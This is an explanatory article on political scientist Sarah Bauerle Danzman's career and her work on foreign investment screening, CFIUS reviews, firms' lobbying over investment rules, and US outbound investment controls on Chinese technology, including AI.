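# Sarah Bauerle Danzman: Career and Work on Foreign Investment and Economic Security

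## Her career in universities, government and policy institutes

Sarah Bauerle Danzman is a political scientist who studies how governments regulate foreign investment and how companies influence those rules. She is an associate professor of international studies at Indiana University Bloomington, where she also directs the Tobias Center for Innovation in International Development. She is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute in Washington. From August 2019 to August 2020, she worked at the State Department on national security reviews of foreign investments. Much of her later writing concerns those reviews or the newer rules on what Americans may invest in abroad.

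She studies foreign direct investment (FDI), which gives a company or person in one country lasting control of, or influence over, a business in another. A Japanese steelmaker buying an American one is FDI, but a Japanese saver buying a few shares in an American steelmaker is not, because the shares bring no real say in how the company runs. Governments mostly want more FDI. In *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025), a hearing published by the House Committee on Financial Services, Jonathan Samford, who heads a lobby for foreign companies operating in the United States, put total FDI there at over $5 trillion and the jobs tied to it at more than 8 million. The worry is that a foreign owner may also get such things as sensitive technology, data about Americans or land beside a military base.

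### Education and university posts

In her curriculum vitae of December 2025, Bauerle Danzman (2025) lists graduating summa cum laude from Villanova University with a bachelor's degree in liberal arts and minors in political science, economics and environmental studies. From 2006 to 2008 she was an analyst at Citigroup Smith Barney, a brokerage, in Asheville, North Carolina. She then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in political science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and spent 2014-15 as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University's Niehaus Center for Globalization and Governance.

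Indiana University hired her as an assistant professor in 2015 and promoted her to associate professor with tenure in 2022. She works in the Department of International Studies, part of the university's Hamilton Lugar School. In 2022 she also became faculty director of the Tobias Center, which supports research on economic development, with an emphasis on measurement and evaluation. On the *Leadership & Initiatives* page of her website, Bauerle Danzman calls herself the center's founding director, but according to her CV she sat on its steering committee from 2016, so some form of the center existed before she became director.

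Her earlier articles are mostly about how governments attract foreign investors through treaties, tax incentives and promotion agencies. She turned to security later, but was already writing about it some months before she joined the State Department. In April 2019, she and the political economist Geoffrey Gertz wrote a piece for The Monkey Cage, a political science blog at *The Washington Post*, on why the US government was making a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr.

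### How CFIUS reviews a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee created in 1975, handles cases like that one. It reviews foreign investments in US businesses for national security risk. This kind of case-by-case review, with power to approve a deal, attach conditions or block it, is called investment screening. The committee's members are the heads of nine departments and offices: the secretaries of the treasury, state, defense, homeland security, commerce and energy, the attorney general, the US trade representative and the president's science adviser. The treasury secretary chairs it.

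Congress has rewritten the rules several times, generally in response to a specific alarming transaction, according to its research staff at the Congressional Research Service (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) traces the 1988 law that put the review process into statute to Japanese purchases of defense-related firms. It traces another law, passed in 2007, to a United Arab Emirates company's plan to take over operations at six US ports.

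The buyer and the American business normally start by working out whether CFIUS has jurisdiction over their deal and whether they must file. Filing is usually voluntary, but it is mandatory for certain deals in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business, and for certain deals involving critical technologies. Companies often file even when they don't have to, because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor" that limits any later action against it. CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time, and the president can order the buyer to sell years afterwards. The parties can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. Benjamin Joseloff, a lawyer who worked on CFIUS matters in government, told the House Committee on Financial Services that CFIUS wants to know who ultimately owns the investor and what ties it has to other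 countries. He said CFIUS also wants to know what technology the American business has, where its facilities are and whether it holds government contracts.

Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign users. They apply to the item, while CFIUS looks at who will own or influence the company that makes it. The two systems overlap because whether a business deals in "critical technology", and so whether its investors must file, can depend on whether its products would need an export license. Joseloff complained that companies therefore pay for export control analysis of things they never export.

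Once Treasury staff judge a notice complete, they send it to all the member agencies, and a 45-day review begins the next business day. CFIUS's published timetable gives the parties three business days to answer each follow-up question, unless they get an extension. Treasury leads the case with a second agency, and the director of national intelligence supplies an analysis of the threat. CFIUS assesses threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Threat* is whether the investor has the intent and capability to do harm. *Vulnerability* is what an investor could exploit about the American business. *Consequence* is the damage to national security if someone did. A hostile buyer of a chain of laundromats would score high on threat but close to nothing on the other two. Brian Reissaus, who was the senior career official for CFIUS from 2018 to 2023, told the House hearing that the law requires credible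 evidence on all three.

If concerns remain after the first 45 days, CFIUS can investigate for another 45, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. It then has three options. It can clear the deal, either because it sees no unresolved risk or because another law, such as export controls, already addresses the problem. It can clear the deal subject to a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that the investors accept. Or it can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide and who alone can prohibit the transaction. Companies that expect a refusal often withdraw first.

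The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example of mitigation in which a US company must control access to certain information systems so that a foreign investor cannot reach sensitive data. Agencies then check compliance through site visits and outside auditors, and CFIUS can fine a company that breaks the terms.

Outright blocks are rare. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents had prohibited 11 transactions by August 2026, and two of those orders never took effect. In 2025, CFIUS handled 140 declarations and 207 notices. More than half of the notices led to investigations, 25 ended in mitigation measures, and in seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because they could not or would not meet the committee's concerns. At the end of that year, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. Most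 of its practical power lies in those conditions, which is one reason arguments about CFIUS are so often about what the government may ask for in them.

The State Department is one of the committee's nine members, all of which receive every complete notice and take part in the committee's decision. How State's staff divide the work is less visible than at the Commerce Department, where the International Trade Administration's *Office of Investment Security* page describes a team that reviews every filed transaction, supplies industry analysis and leads the reviews that call for Commerce's expertise. State presumably contributes in a similar way, using its expertise in foreign relations.

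### The State Department year, 2019-2020

Bauerle Danzman got there through an International Affairs Fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organization and research institute based in New York. The program began in 1967 and, according to CFR's *CFR Welcomes Visiting Fellows* (2019), is part of an effort to create more "scholar-practitioners" in foreign policy. Her award was worth $100,000, and her project was on reforming US investment screening at a time when more multinational companies have ties to foreign states.

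She spent the fellowship in the department's Office of Investment Affairs. In *Dr. Sarah Bauerle Danzman testifies before the House Committee on Financial Services* (2025), she says she was a policy adviser and CFIUS staffer there. Her Atlantic Council biography, *Sarah Bauerle Danzman*, lists the second role as "foreign investment security case analyst." The job titles suggest she worked on both individual filings and the policy around them.

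The specific filings are not publicly identified. The law forbids CFIUS to disclose what companies submit, with limited exceptions, and the committee will not confirm that it is reviewing a given deal. Its published totals for 2020 show 187 notices, 126 declarations and 88 investigations opened.

Her year fell in the middle of the largest overhaul of CFIUS since 2007. Congress had passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in August 2018. Until then, the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. Reissaus recalled that Chinese investment was then at its peak, and that CFIUS was seeing more and more deals that raised security risks but fell outside its jurisdiction. For example, a foreign fund might take a small stake and a board seat in a chip designer and learn a good deal without controlling the company.

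FIRRMA let CFIUS review such noncontrolling investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also let CFIUS review some purchases and leases of land near military installations or at ports and airports. The law does not single out investors from any one country, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *International Affairs* page, but investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can qualify for exemption from some of the rules.

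Most of a statute like that can't operate without regulations, and Treasury issued them while Bauerle Danzman was at the State Department. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the department released the two main sets of rules on January 13, 2020, and they took effect a month later. An online system for filing cases opened on May 20 and became compulsory on June 1, and companies could pay their filing fees through it from August 9. Bauerle Danzman saw the first six months of the new regime. In September, just after she left, Treasury changed the test for which critical technology deals required a filing.

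She has said little in public about the work itself. At the 2025 House hearing, she recalled that the difficulty of attracting experts in emerging technologies to government "came up often" during her time on the committee. That matters because CFIUS lists semiconductors, artificial intelligence and quantum computing among its priorities. Reissaus was more optimistic, saying that FIRRMA had given the agencies money and the power to hire specialists directly, and that he had seen more technical experts with doctorates arrive at Treasury as a result. Both accounts could be right, since she was describing 2019-20 and he was describing a change over several years.

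One year at one of nine agencies gave her limited experience of the committee's work, and she does not claim more. When asked at the same hearing about recent cases, she replied that she was not privy to the committee's negotiations. The year did give her a working knowledge of how a review runs, which few academic specialists on investment have. She used some of that knowledge at Indiana in spring 2022, when she taught a short course on how the State Department and the National Security Council make decisions and write memos.

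### Posts since 2020

The Atlantic Council made her a nonresident senior fellow in 2021. She belongs to its Economic Statecraft Initiative, which works on sanctions and other uses of economic power in foreign policy. She was also a scholar in residence in the 2023-24 academic year, with $50,000 in support. The council has published most of her commentary on the sale of US Steel and jointly published her main proposal on limiting US investment in Chinese technology.

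Since 2023 she has also been founding co-editor-in-chief of *Law & Geoeconomics*, a peer-reviewed journal from the Dutch publisher Brill on economic statecraft, economic security and related ideas. The *Policy* page of her website also lists her, without dates, as a senior advisory fellow at CELIS, a European institute that runs an annual forum on investment screening. She had spoken at its events since 2021. According to her newest biography, *Sarah Bauerle Danzman*, which seems to date from mid-2026, she continues to advise allied and partner governments on designing and running investment screening systems.

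Her link with CFR has also continued beyond the fellowship. She joined as a term member in 2020 and later served on its task force on economic security. The newest biography lists her as a life member, but the home page of her website still lists her as a "term member" (Bauerle Danzman, 2025). Most likely, her status changed in 2026 and the website has not been updated.

One affiliation gives her a commercial interest in the subject she writes about. Some time between her State Department year and her promotion in 2022, she became a senior advisor at Resolute Strategic Services, a consultancy that helps clients before, during and after CFIUS reviews. In the firm's announcement, its founder, Greg Goldner, praised her insight into the State Department's decision making. Resolute's clients would generally gain from lighter and more predictable reviews, which she broadly recommends, though the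 firm itself might benefit more from complicated ones. Nothing suggests that the post has shaped her views, but a reader weighing her advice on CFIUS should know about it.

It is unclear whether she is still a senior advisor at the firm. She held the post in May 2024, according to a witness biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and the Atlantic Council still listed it in September 2026. But it is missing from her December 2025 CV and the mid-2026 biography, and she did not mention it when she described her background in her prepared remarks to the House in July 2025. Institutes are often slow to update their staff pages, so the post may well have ended, though neither she nor the firm appears to have announced it.

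## Research on how companies shape foreign investment rules

Before she turned to security, Bauerle Danzman mostly studied why governments open their economies to foreign companies. Large domestic firms often support opening up, even though they seem to have reason to resist, since foreign entrants are usually more productive, push up wages and take customers. Her 2019 book, *Merging Interests*, begins with India's decision in June 2016 to drop approval requirements for foreign direct investment in most sectors and let foreigners own larger shares of companies in industries such as retail, airlines and pharmaceuticals. Unions representing government employees announced an indefinite strike, but Indian drug companies welcomed the change, arguing that lighter scrutiny of foreign takeovers would benefit domestic firms.

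The leading theories held that foreign capital lowers the returns to local capital but brings workers jobs and higher wages, so they predicted that countries would open up to it when workers gained political power. The political scientist Sonal Pandya, for example, found that between 1970 and 2000 democracies restricted about 6 percent less of their manufacturing and service industries than other countries did. Bauerle Danzman objects that many non-democracies opened up too, and that unions hardly ever campaign for opening up.

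The public doesn't pay much attention to foreign investment. Bauerle Danzman's search of news stories from 1970 to April 2016 found 21,326 that mentioned foreign investment and protest, compared with 448,819 that mentioned trade and protest. She thinks investment law is usually an example of what the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls "quiet politics", in which organized interest groups settle policy out of public view.

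### How expensive credit changes what firms want

Her explanation starts with bank lending, which governments in many countries once controlled by capping interest rates, telling banks which industries to lend to and subsidizing credit for favored companies. Large, well-connected firms could borrow cheaply to expand, so they had little need for foreign partners and lobbied to keep foreign investors out, or at least to limit them to minority stakes.

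When the government stops directing credit, those firms can no longer borrow at a discount. They still need money to operate and grow, and a foreign company can supply it by buying part of the business. If borrowing becomes expensive enough, the owners value that money more than protection and press the government to relax its limits on foreign ownership. They often succeed because they are organized and few other people follow the issue.

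Bauerle Danzman's (2020) *Foreign direct investment policy, domestic firms, and financial constraints*, a shorter companion to the book, won a prize for the best article of the year in *Business and Politics*. In it, the owner's payoff is U = βV + D, where β is the owner's share of the company, V is the company's value, and D is the "private benefits of control", meaning whatever the owner can divert for personal use. A loan leaves β and D unchanged, but the interest lowers V. Selling shares on the stock market reduces β, and small shareholders usually want legal protections that reduce D. A foreign direct investor may not need those protections, but it will help run the company and so will want part of D for itself.

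In an invented example, a family that owns a cement company needs $100 million for a new plant. While the market is closed to foreigners, the company makes $20 million a year before interest, and the family gets another $2 million in private benefits. A state bank lends the money at 4 percent, so after $4 million in interest the family ends up with $18 million a year. Opening the market would increase competition, cutting the profit before interest to $16 million and the family's total to $14 million, so the family lobbies to keep the market closed.

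Then a banking reform raises the company's interest rate to 15 percent. In a closed market, the family now gets only $7 million. In an open one, a foreign cement maker would pay $100 million for half the company, which would then need no loan. The family would get half of the $16 million profit plus, say, $1 million in private benefits, for a total of $9 million, so it now lobbies to open the market. It would gain even more if it were the only company allowed a foreign partner, but ownership limits normally cover a whole industry. A small rival that can't attract a foreign partner faces more competition and gets no foreign money. This is why Bauerle Danzman thinks opening a market to foreign investment can entrench big firms and make the market less competitive.

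### How well the evidence fits

The article's main test compares an index of banking reform with the share of industries in which a country excludes foreign companies or limits them to minority stakes. It covers 69 countries, with data through 2000. When a country's reform score rose by one standard deviation, its restrictions fell the next year by 7.2 percent of a standard deviation. The article's introduction mistakenly describes this as restricting foreigners in "roughly 7 percent less industries", but the figure is a percentage of a standard deviation, not of industries. The effect is small for a single year, but restrictions persist from year to year, and the model's coefficients imply that a lasting reform would eventually lower them by about 18 percent of a standard deviation.

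Some of the detailed results support her reasoning. Loosening interest rate controls predicted fewer restrictions on foreign investors, but privatizing banks did not, which suggests that credit matters more than general support for free markets. Banking reforms also tended to come before FDI reforms. Controlling for other possible causes, such as democracy, economic crises and loans from the International Monetary Fund, barely changed the estimate, though it then just missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

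A second test covers up to 166 countries from 2000 to 2015. The banking index ends in 2005, so she uses banks' net interest margin instead, which is roughly the gap between what they earn on loans and what they pay for funds. She takes wide margins as a sign that the government still steers cheap credit to connected firms. Countries with margins one standard deviation wider made about 21 percent fewer liberalizing changes. The measure is fairly indirect, because a wide margin also means loans are expensive for most borrowers, and she acknowledges that a measure of regulation would have been better.

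If firms want foreign money, industries that need a lot of capital should open to foreign investment first, especially after banking reform. The banking index gives this some support, but the interest margin suggests the opposite, and Bauerle Danzman calls the results inconclusive. The evidence on political connections is stronger. Banking reform predicted FDI reform mainly in countries with corrupt governments or weak bureaucracies, where well-connected firms presumably have the most influence. The party in power made little difference.

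None of these tests includes direct evidence of companies lobbying for foreign investment, so the case studies in *Merging Interests* (2019) are important. They compare Malaysia and Indonesia from 1965 to 2016, according to the publisher's page. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Malaysian manufacturers argued that their industry needed foreign capital to survive, while Indonesian firms mostly opposed it and wanted to reserve most industries for domestic and state-owned companies. A financial crisis is evidently not enough to change firms' minds. This fits Bauerle Danzman's view that only a lasting loss of cheap credit will, because foreign investment arrives too slowly to help in an emergency.

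Some scholars whose work the book disputes received it warmly. Pandya endorsed it for the publisher. *Merging Interests*, Bauerle Danzman's web page on the book, lists Erica Owen as a discussant on a 2022 conference panel. Owen's research attributes restrictions on FDI in rich countries to strong unions.

In some of her other work, companies have less leverage over governments. Bauerle Danzman describes a study with Alexander Slaski of tax incentives in Latin America from 2010 to 2017 in *Scholarship*, the research page of her website. Companies were more likely to get incentives if they were already established in the country and would find it hard to leave. If governments were giving in to threats to leave, the most mobile companies should have been the most likely to get them. She and Slaski conclude that governments mainly use incentives for their own economic and political aims.

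### The spread of investment screening

By the time the book appeared, many rich countries were adding restrictions. In *Mapping the Characteristics of Foreign Investment Screening Mechanisms* (2023), Bauerle Danzman and Sophie Meunier, a political scientist at Princeton, introduced a dataset to track them, PRISM (Politics and Regulation of Investment Screening Mechanisms). It records how seven features of screening rules changed from 2007 to 2021 in members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Academics can download it for free.

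Bauerle Danzman and Meunier (2023) report that the number of screening mechanisms in the OECD had doubled since 2007. Governments also moved toward rules that let them review investments in any sector. These trends began before the COVID-19 pandemic and sped up after it started. PRISM describes the rules but not how governments apply them, so a strict law that a country rarely uses would look as restrictive as one that blocks many deals.

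The European Union changed especially quickly. It had long resisted using economic policy for security purposes and began building tools to do so only in 2017. It created a screening framework in 2019, and almost all member states have since adopted or strengthened their own mechanisms, or at least discussed doing so. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier (2023) use PRISM in *Naïve no more* to compare the national systems, and consider public debt, Chinese investment, research spending and geography as possible explanations for the differences. They argue that governments did not design these systems to protect domestic firms from competition, and that security reasoning had displaced economic reasoning about foreign takeovers.

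Bauerle Danzman and Meunier explain the timing by arguing that outside events persuaded European leaders that they had to change, while conditions inside the EU made change politically possible. The global causes they emphasize are China's rise as an investor, new technology that gives ordinary products security implications, and countries copying one another. The EU also stood to gain authority over security, which national governments have traditionally kept to themselves, by treating it as partly a commercial matter. These explanations are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed because Chinese investment, new technology and imitation all grew over the same period.

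### Why global companies haven't stopped it

In *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, Bauerle Danzman (2025) tries to explain why multinationals and investment funds have put up so little resistance to the spread of investment screening. They bear much of the cost, and scholars of globalization usually regard them as among the most powerful lobbies. The spread of screening is therefore puzzling if companies are as influential as *Merging Interests* suggests.

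Her explanation relies on "securitization", an older idea in international relations. Politicians securitize an issue when they persuade people that it threatens the nation's survival, which lets them bypass normal political bargaining. She argues that this makes lobbying against economic rules risky. Officials usually depend on companies for technical information, but now they suspect the companies of putting a foreign rival first. Complaining about costs can backfire, because a company that says losing Chinese investors would hurt it badly also reveals how much it depends on them. The company may also lose customers who think it unpatriotic, and politicians won't want to be seen doing it favors.

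Some companies therefore stay out of the debate, while others work through trade associations, where no single firm stands out, and submit technical comments on draft regulations instead of arguing in public. But associations are hard to organize, since every member would like the others to do the work. Organizing is even harder when nobody knows whom a rule will hurt, and few firms can predict whether they will someday want a foreign investor that CFIUS would object to. Bauerle Danzman therefore expects the least resistance from companies when an issue is strongly treated as a matter of national security and its costs are uncertain. Her theory doesn't apply to traditional defense contractors, who know how to work with the security establishment and benefit from it.

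Her test case is FIRRMA, the 2018 law that expanded CFIUS's powers. Only four of the 27 witnesses at seven congressional hearings came from the technology or financial industries. The House bill's sponsor, Robert Pittenger, said that some American companies had to decide "whose national security they really care about: America's or China's?" Twelve business associations signed a letter supporting the final bill, although a former official told her industry would have preferred to defeat it.

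She also compares lobbying on CFIUS and FIRRMA with lobbying on other major economic issues:

| Issue | Lobbying spending | Share from associations | Organizations lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS and FIRRMA | $582 million | 60.8% | 242 |
| Tariffs under Sections 232 and 301 | $1,196 million | 57.4% | 1,265 |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership trade deal | $3,335 million | 47.6% | 1,829 |
| Data security | $4,644 million | 46.2% | 2,216 |

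The numbers fit her theory but are weak evidence for it. A big trade deal affects far more companies than a law on foreign stakes in sensitive businesses, so it would attract more lobbying even if nobody was afraid to speak. The organizations that did lobby on CFIUS also spent freely, an average of about $2.4 million each, more than on any of the other three issues. The dollar figures are probably too high, since US disclosure forms give one total for everything a client lobbied on in a quarter.

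Treasury received 56 comments on the main draft regulations, and 43 of them asked it to scale back its authority in some way. Only a few wanted stricter rules, including two from the steel industry, so protectionism explains little of the response. Of the 13 individual companies that commented, eight were foreign and only one, Motorola Solutions, was a major American firm. The semiconductor industry mostly did not comment, even though the law affected it more than most industries.

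Bauerle Danzman concludes that companies have their best chance of influence in this kind of quiet, technical work, but her evidence doesn't really support that. Treasury kept mandatory filing and rejected calls for a long list of exempt countries. She identifies only one substantive change, which was to leave anonymized medical data out of the definition of sensitive personal data. Treasury also added examples to make the rules clearer.

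Companies won a bigger concession from Congress, where the debate was public, than any they got from Treasury. The original bill would have let CFIUS review some American investments abroad, but lobbyists got that provision removed after an IBM executive publicly attacked the bill. Bauerle Danzman rightly sees this victory as limited, calling it the exception that proves the rule, because industry had to accept stronger export controls in return and the government later regulated outbound investment anyway.

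She presents the article as a plausibility check, not a definitive test. It covers one law in one country, and she developed the theory partly from that case. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a company may say nothing out of fear, because it doesn't care much, or because it is happy to let its association speak. A stronger test would follow the same companies across several issues, only some of them securitized.

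### How the two theories fit together

The two theories mostly apply under different conditions. *Merging Interests* explains what large domestic firms want and assumes that they usually get it when the public isn't paying attention. "Securitized political economy" explains why companies lose influence once politicians make investment the subject of a prominent public debate about national security. Under this theory, the older accounts of lobbying still apply in other cases.

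Companies want much the same things in both works. Commenters on FIRRMA repeatedly raised regulatory uncertainty and access to capital. An association of biotechnology companies told Treasury that venture investment in American biotech had fallen 20 percent under a pilot version of the rules, while funding in Europe had risen. Together, the two theories predict that if credit became expensive in a country just as foreign investment became a security issue, firms would want foreign money, ask for it quietly through associations and mostly fail to get it. Neither work tests this prediction.

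The later article undercuts one of her earlier suggestions. In 2020, Bauerle Danzman wondered whether government support for banks after the 2008 financial crisis had helped produce new barriers to FDI. In *What explains the politics of foreign direct investment (FDI) policy?*, a summary published by Cambridge University Press, she added that more active industrial policy could make domestic firms protectionist again. On that account, companies would be behind the new restrictions. But they were not behind FIRRMA, and her work with Meunier suggests they weren't the main force in Europe either. The credit explanation may still hold for ordinary ownership limits, but it doesn't explain security screening.

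*Merging Interests* treats companies' influence as a source of inequality. In the 2025 article, Bauerle Danzman also worries that if companies stay weak, those that need government permission to trade and invest will have to keep political leaders happy and will stop acting as a check on them.

Both theories depend on ties between companies and officials that are hard to observe. Bauerle Danzman's largest research grant, *The Political Economy of Business-Government Connections*, funds research on these ties. According to her CV, the National Science Foundation awarded her and her frequent co-author William Kindred Winecoff $449,567 for the project in 2020 and added $79,679 in 2024. In December 2025, the two were still working on a paper about social connections between business and government in different countries.

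She was preparing other papers at that point, including one on how companies learn from CFIUS reviews and another, with Meunier, on how one economic security rule leads to the next. In 2024 she received a small university grant to use large language models to code regulatory uncertainty in companies' securities filings, which might help her measure the uncertain costs in her theory. "Securitized political economy" appeared in print in March 2026, but as of June her research page listed no new papers dated 2026.

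## Proposals for limiting US investment in Chinese technology

Since 2022, Bauerle Danzman has argued that Congress left a gap in 2018 when it chose stronger export controls instead of CFIUS reviews of American investments abroad. Much of her policy work has been about how outbound investment controls could close that gap without doing more harm than good. These controls prohibit a country's investors from making certain investments abroad or require investors to report them.

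### What export controls miss

Export controls can stop an American company from sending a chip design to China, but they can't easily stop an American investor from teaching a Chinese chip company how to run a factory. Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official who had spent a decade working on CFIUS matters, wrote about this gap in *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), a paper from the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute. They pointed out that making good chips in large numbers takes experienced managers as well as equipment and money. They also noted that the US government had restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, but no law barred Americans from investing in it.

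Bauerle Danzman explained the problem in more detail to the Senate Banking Committee that September, in testimony that the Atlantic Council published as *Bauerle Danzman testifies to the Senate Banking Committee on examining outbound investment* (2023). Research on foreign direct investment shows that local firms learn from the multinationals they supply, becoming more likely to export and making better, more complex products. Venture capital funds, which buy small stakes in young companies, often do even more. They advise founders, sit on boards and introduce customers and later investors, and their decision to invest shows others that the company has passed a serious check. She calls these contributions intangible benefits. The research, which is about economic development in general, shows that investors can pass on skills but doesn't measure how much Americans have helped China's military.

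Bauerle Danzman was careful not to overstate the scale of US investment in China. US companies then had about $118 billion of direct investment there, or 1.8 percent of their total abroad, compared with 61.4 percent in Europe. US venture funds had put about $60 billion into Chinese startups since 2010. Her *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) reported that US investment in China in 2023 was only 30 percent of its 2021 value, excluding greenfield investment, in which a company builds a new operation. She thought US policy and Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies had probably both contributed to the fall. The data came from filings, news articles and press releases, so they missed unannounced deals. This was one of her main reasons for wanting investors to report their deals.

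### From screening to fixed rules

*Sand in the Silicon* proposed two phases. In the first, lasting 12 to 18 months, Americans would report any stake in a Chinese company whose products would fall under US export controls if they came from the United States. The government would ban investment in companies making items under the US arms embargo on China. It would also expand the CMIC list of Chinese military and surveillance companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy. In the second phase, a committee with powers like those of CFIUS would screen investments in Chinese chip companies case by case.

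Bauerle Danzman already had doubts about screening when she testified that same month. CFIUS can demand technical information from the American company in a deal, but a Chinese company might refuse to provide it, or the Chinese government might forbid it to answer. An American multinational could also send the money through a third country. She told senators to adopt screening only if they were reasonably sure that the US government could monitor and enforce it.

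By May 2024, Bauerle Danzman had dropped the idea. She asked the commission to support a system of bans and reporting "rather than a screening apparatus". She gave much the same practical reasons as in 2022, and added that clear rules let investors plan. The drawback is that a fixed rule will ban some harmless deals and miss some harmful ones that fall just outside it. She acknowledges that startups are the hardest case, because nobody may know yet what their technology is for.

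Bauerle Danzman proposed using the CMIC list to lower what venture funds expect to earn from certain Chinese startups. A fund makes its money when a startup goes public or another company buys it, often more than a decade after the first investment. If the government announces that it will list companies in a certain field, funds know that Americans won't be able to buy those companies' shares. Investing in that field then looks less profitable, and a fund may invest elsewhere. The effect depends on how much the startups need American buyers. She notes that stock markets outside the United States are worth about $62.8 trillion, so a successful Chinese company could probably find other buyers.

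### Sector rules, sanctions lists and supply chains

Some members of Congress wanted to put Chinese companies on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, the main US sanctions list, instead of restricting whole sectors. Listing a company freezes its assets and largely cuts it off from the dollar. Supporters argued that a sector rule binds only Americans, so a Japanese or Saudi fund could replace them, while foreign investors who need dollars would have to comply with the SDN list. Listing a company would also block passive investment in its shares, which most sector rules would still allow.

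Bauerle Danzman replied that overusing the SDN list encourages governments and companies to avoid the dollar, which weakens other sanctions and makes money laundering harder to trace. Officials also need substantial evidence against each company, which can sue to get off the list. They are unlikely to have that evidence about a startup whose technology has no military use yet. She also thought banning passive investment would do little, since it provides only money, which China can get elsewhere. She objected mainly to the SDN list, though, and wanted a bigger role for the milder CMIC list.

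Others also mixed the two approaches. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University technology policy center, proposed restricting AI investment by listing particular Chinese users of the technology, as they recall in *A guide to the proposed outbound investment regulations*. A 2025 House bill, *To protect the national security of the United States by imposing sanctions*, combined sanctions on Chinese persons with investment bans and reporting.

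The argument about supply chains began with a 2021 bill from Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn to have the government review deals that would move critical production to rival countries. The idea was popular at the time because the pandemic had just shown how fragile some supplies were. Bauerle Danzman objected that much of the production had already left. She argued that blocking a company's next factory in China wouldn't make an American factory profitable, but subsidies might. She also warned that companies would find it easier to challenge such decisions in court, and that allies might copy the policy and use it against the United States.

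Her argument is strongest for industries that have already moved abroad. A review could still prevent new dependence, which is a reasonable goal even if it brings no production back to the United States. *Sand in the Silicon* also suggested that investment controls could slow the growth of Chinese producers of simpler technology if those producers were crowding out safer suppliers.

### The intangible benefits test

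In her 2024 statement, Bauerle Danzman argued that Treasury's early plans relied too much on an investor's formal control or special rights. In China, people often exercise influence informally, whatever the contract says. She proposed covering an investment if it met any one of four conditions:

1. The US investor has a role in substantive decisions about the company.
2. The investor carries out one of a set of specified activities for the company, such as providing management expertise.
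3. The investment gives the investor control, with the threshold set as a clear percentage.
4. The investment gives the investor certain management or governance rights short of control.

Suppose a California venture fund pays $4 million for 6 percent of a Chinese company that is developing a large language model. The fund gets no board seat or special rights and takes no part in the company's decisions, so on paper it is a passive investor. But over the next few months, one of its partners coaches the founders on building an engineering team and introduces them to several researchers, two of whom they hire. The coaching counts as management expertise, so the investment meets the second condition.

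If the partner had only made introductions, the answer would depend on which activities the regulators had specified. They would have good reason to include recruiting, because Treasury's 2024 draft in the Federal Register lists managerial assistance and access to talent networks among the intangible benefits that worry the government.

One weakness of her test is that the fund in the invented case could truthfully call itself passive when it invests and start helping the company a year later, so someone would have to keep monitoring it. Bauerle Danzman also worried that investors would switch to business consulting to avoid the rules. Her test might not prevent this, because a consultant who owns no part of the company hasn't made an investment.

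Treasury chose a simpler rule. The final version generally covers any purchase of shares in a private Chinese company doing the restricted work, but exempts certain passive investments. The California fund's purchase would be covered even if the partner never spoke to the founders. The fund's obligations would depend on the company's AI.

### Which AI companies the rules cover

In 2022, Bauerle Danzman doubted that investment rules could cover AI well. The government's list of critical technologies included categories as broad as "machine learning", from which an investor could learn very little. She suggested that it might be easier to restrict investment in the advanced machines that print chip designs onto silicon. Advanced AI needs advanced chips, so those limits would affect AI too.

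Treasury's first plan, published in 2023, covered AI systems intended for military or surveillance use. In *Comments on Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues (2023) asked Treasury to amend a standard based on whether a system was "exclusively used" for a restricted purpose, add technical criteria to cover the most advanced models whatever their use, and add restrictions on particular bad actors. Under a strict reading of the "exclusively used" standard, a company could presumably avoid the rules by also selling its military image software to a few hospitals. The five signatories included Kilcrease and specialists in AI policy, so it is impossible to tell which ideas were Bauerle Danzman's.

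The Treasury program that took effect on January 2, 2025 has two tiers for AI. One bans Americans from investing in a Chinese company developing a system designed exclusively, or intended, for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. The ban also applies if the company trains a system with more than 10^25 computing operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold is 10^24.

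Americans must report investments in companies developing less sensitive systems. These include systems trained with more than 10^23 operations and those intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots. The California fund would therefore have to report its investment if training the Chinese model took 3 × 10^24 operations, and could not invest if training took 2 × 10^25. The fund would have no obligation if the model were small and had no sensitive use.

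This is close to what the joint comments requested. The word "exclusively" remained, but intended use became a separate ground for a ban, and the computing thresholds cover powerful general models. In a second set of comments on the 2024 draft, Bauerle Danzman, Fist and colleagues (2024) welcomed the progress on AI, but they thought the draft's restrictions on particular companies would have little practical effect and asked Treasury to expand them.

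In October 2026, Treasury proposed replacing the tiers with a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The ban would cover far more than superhuman machines, although the proposal calls AI "super intelligence". For example, the California fund could not invest even if the company made a simple chatbot for ordering lunch.

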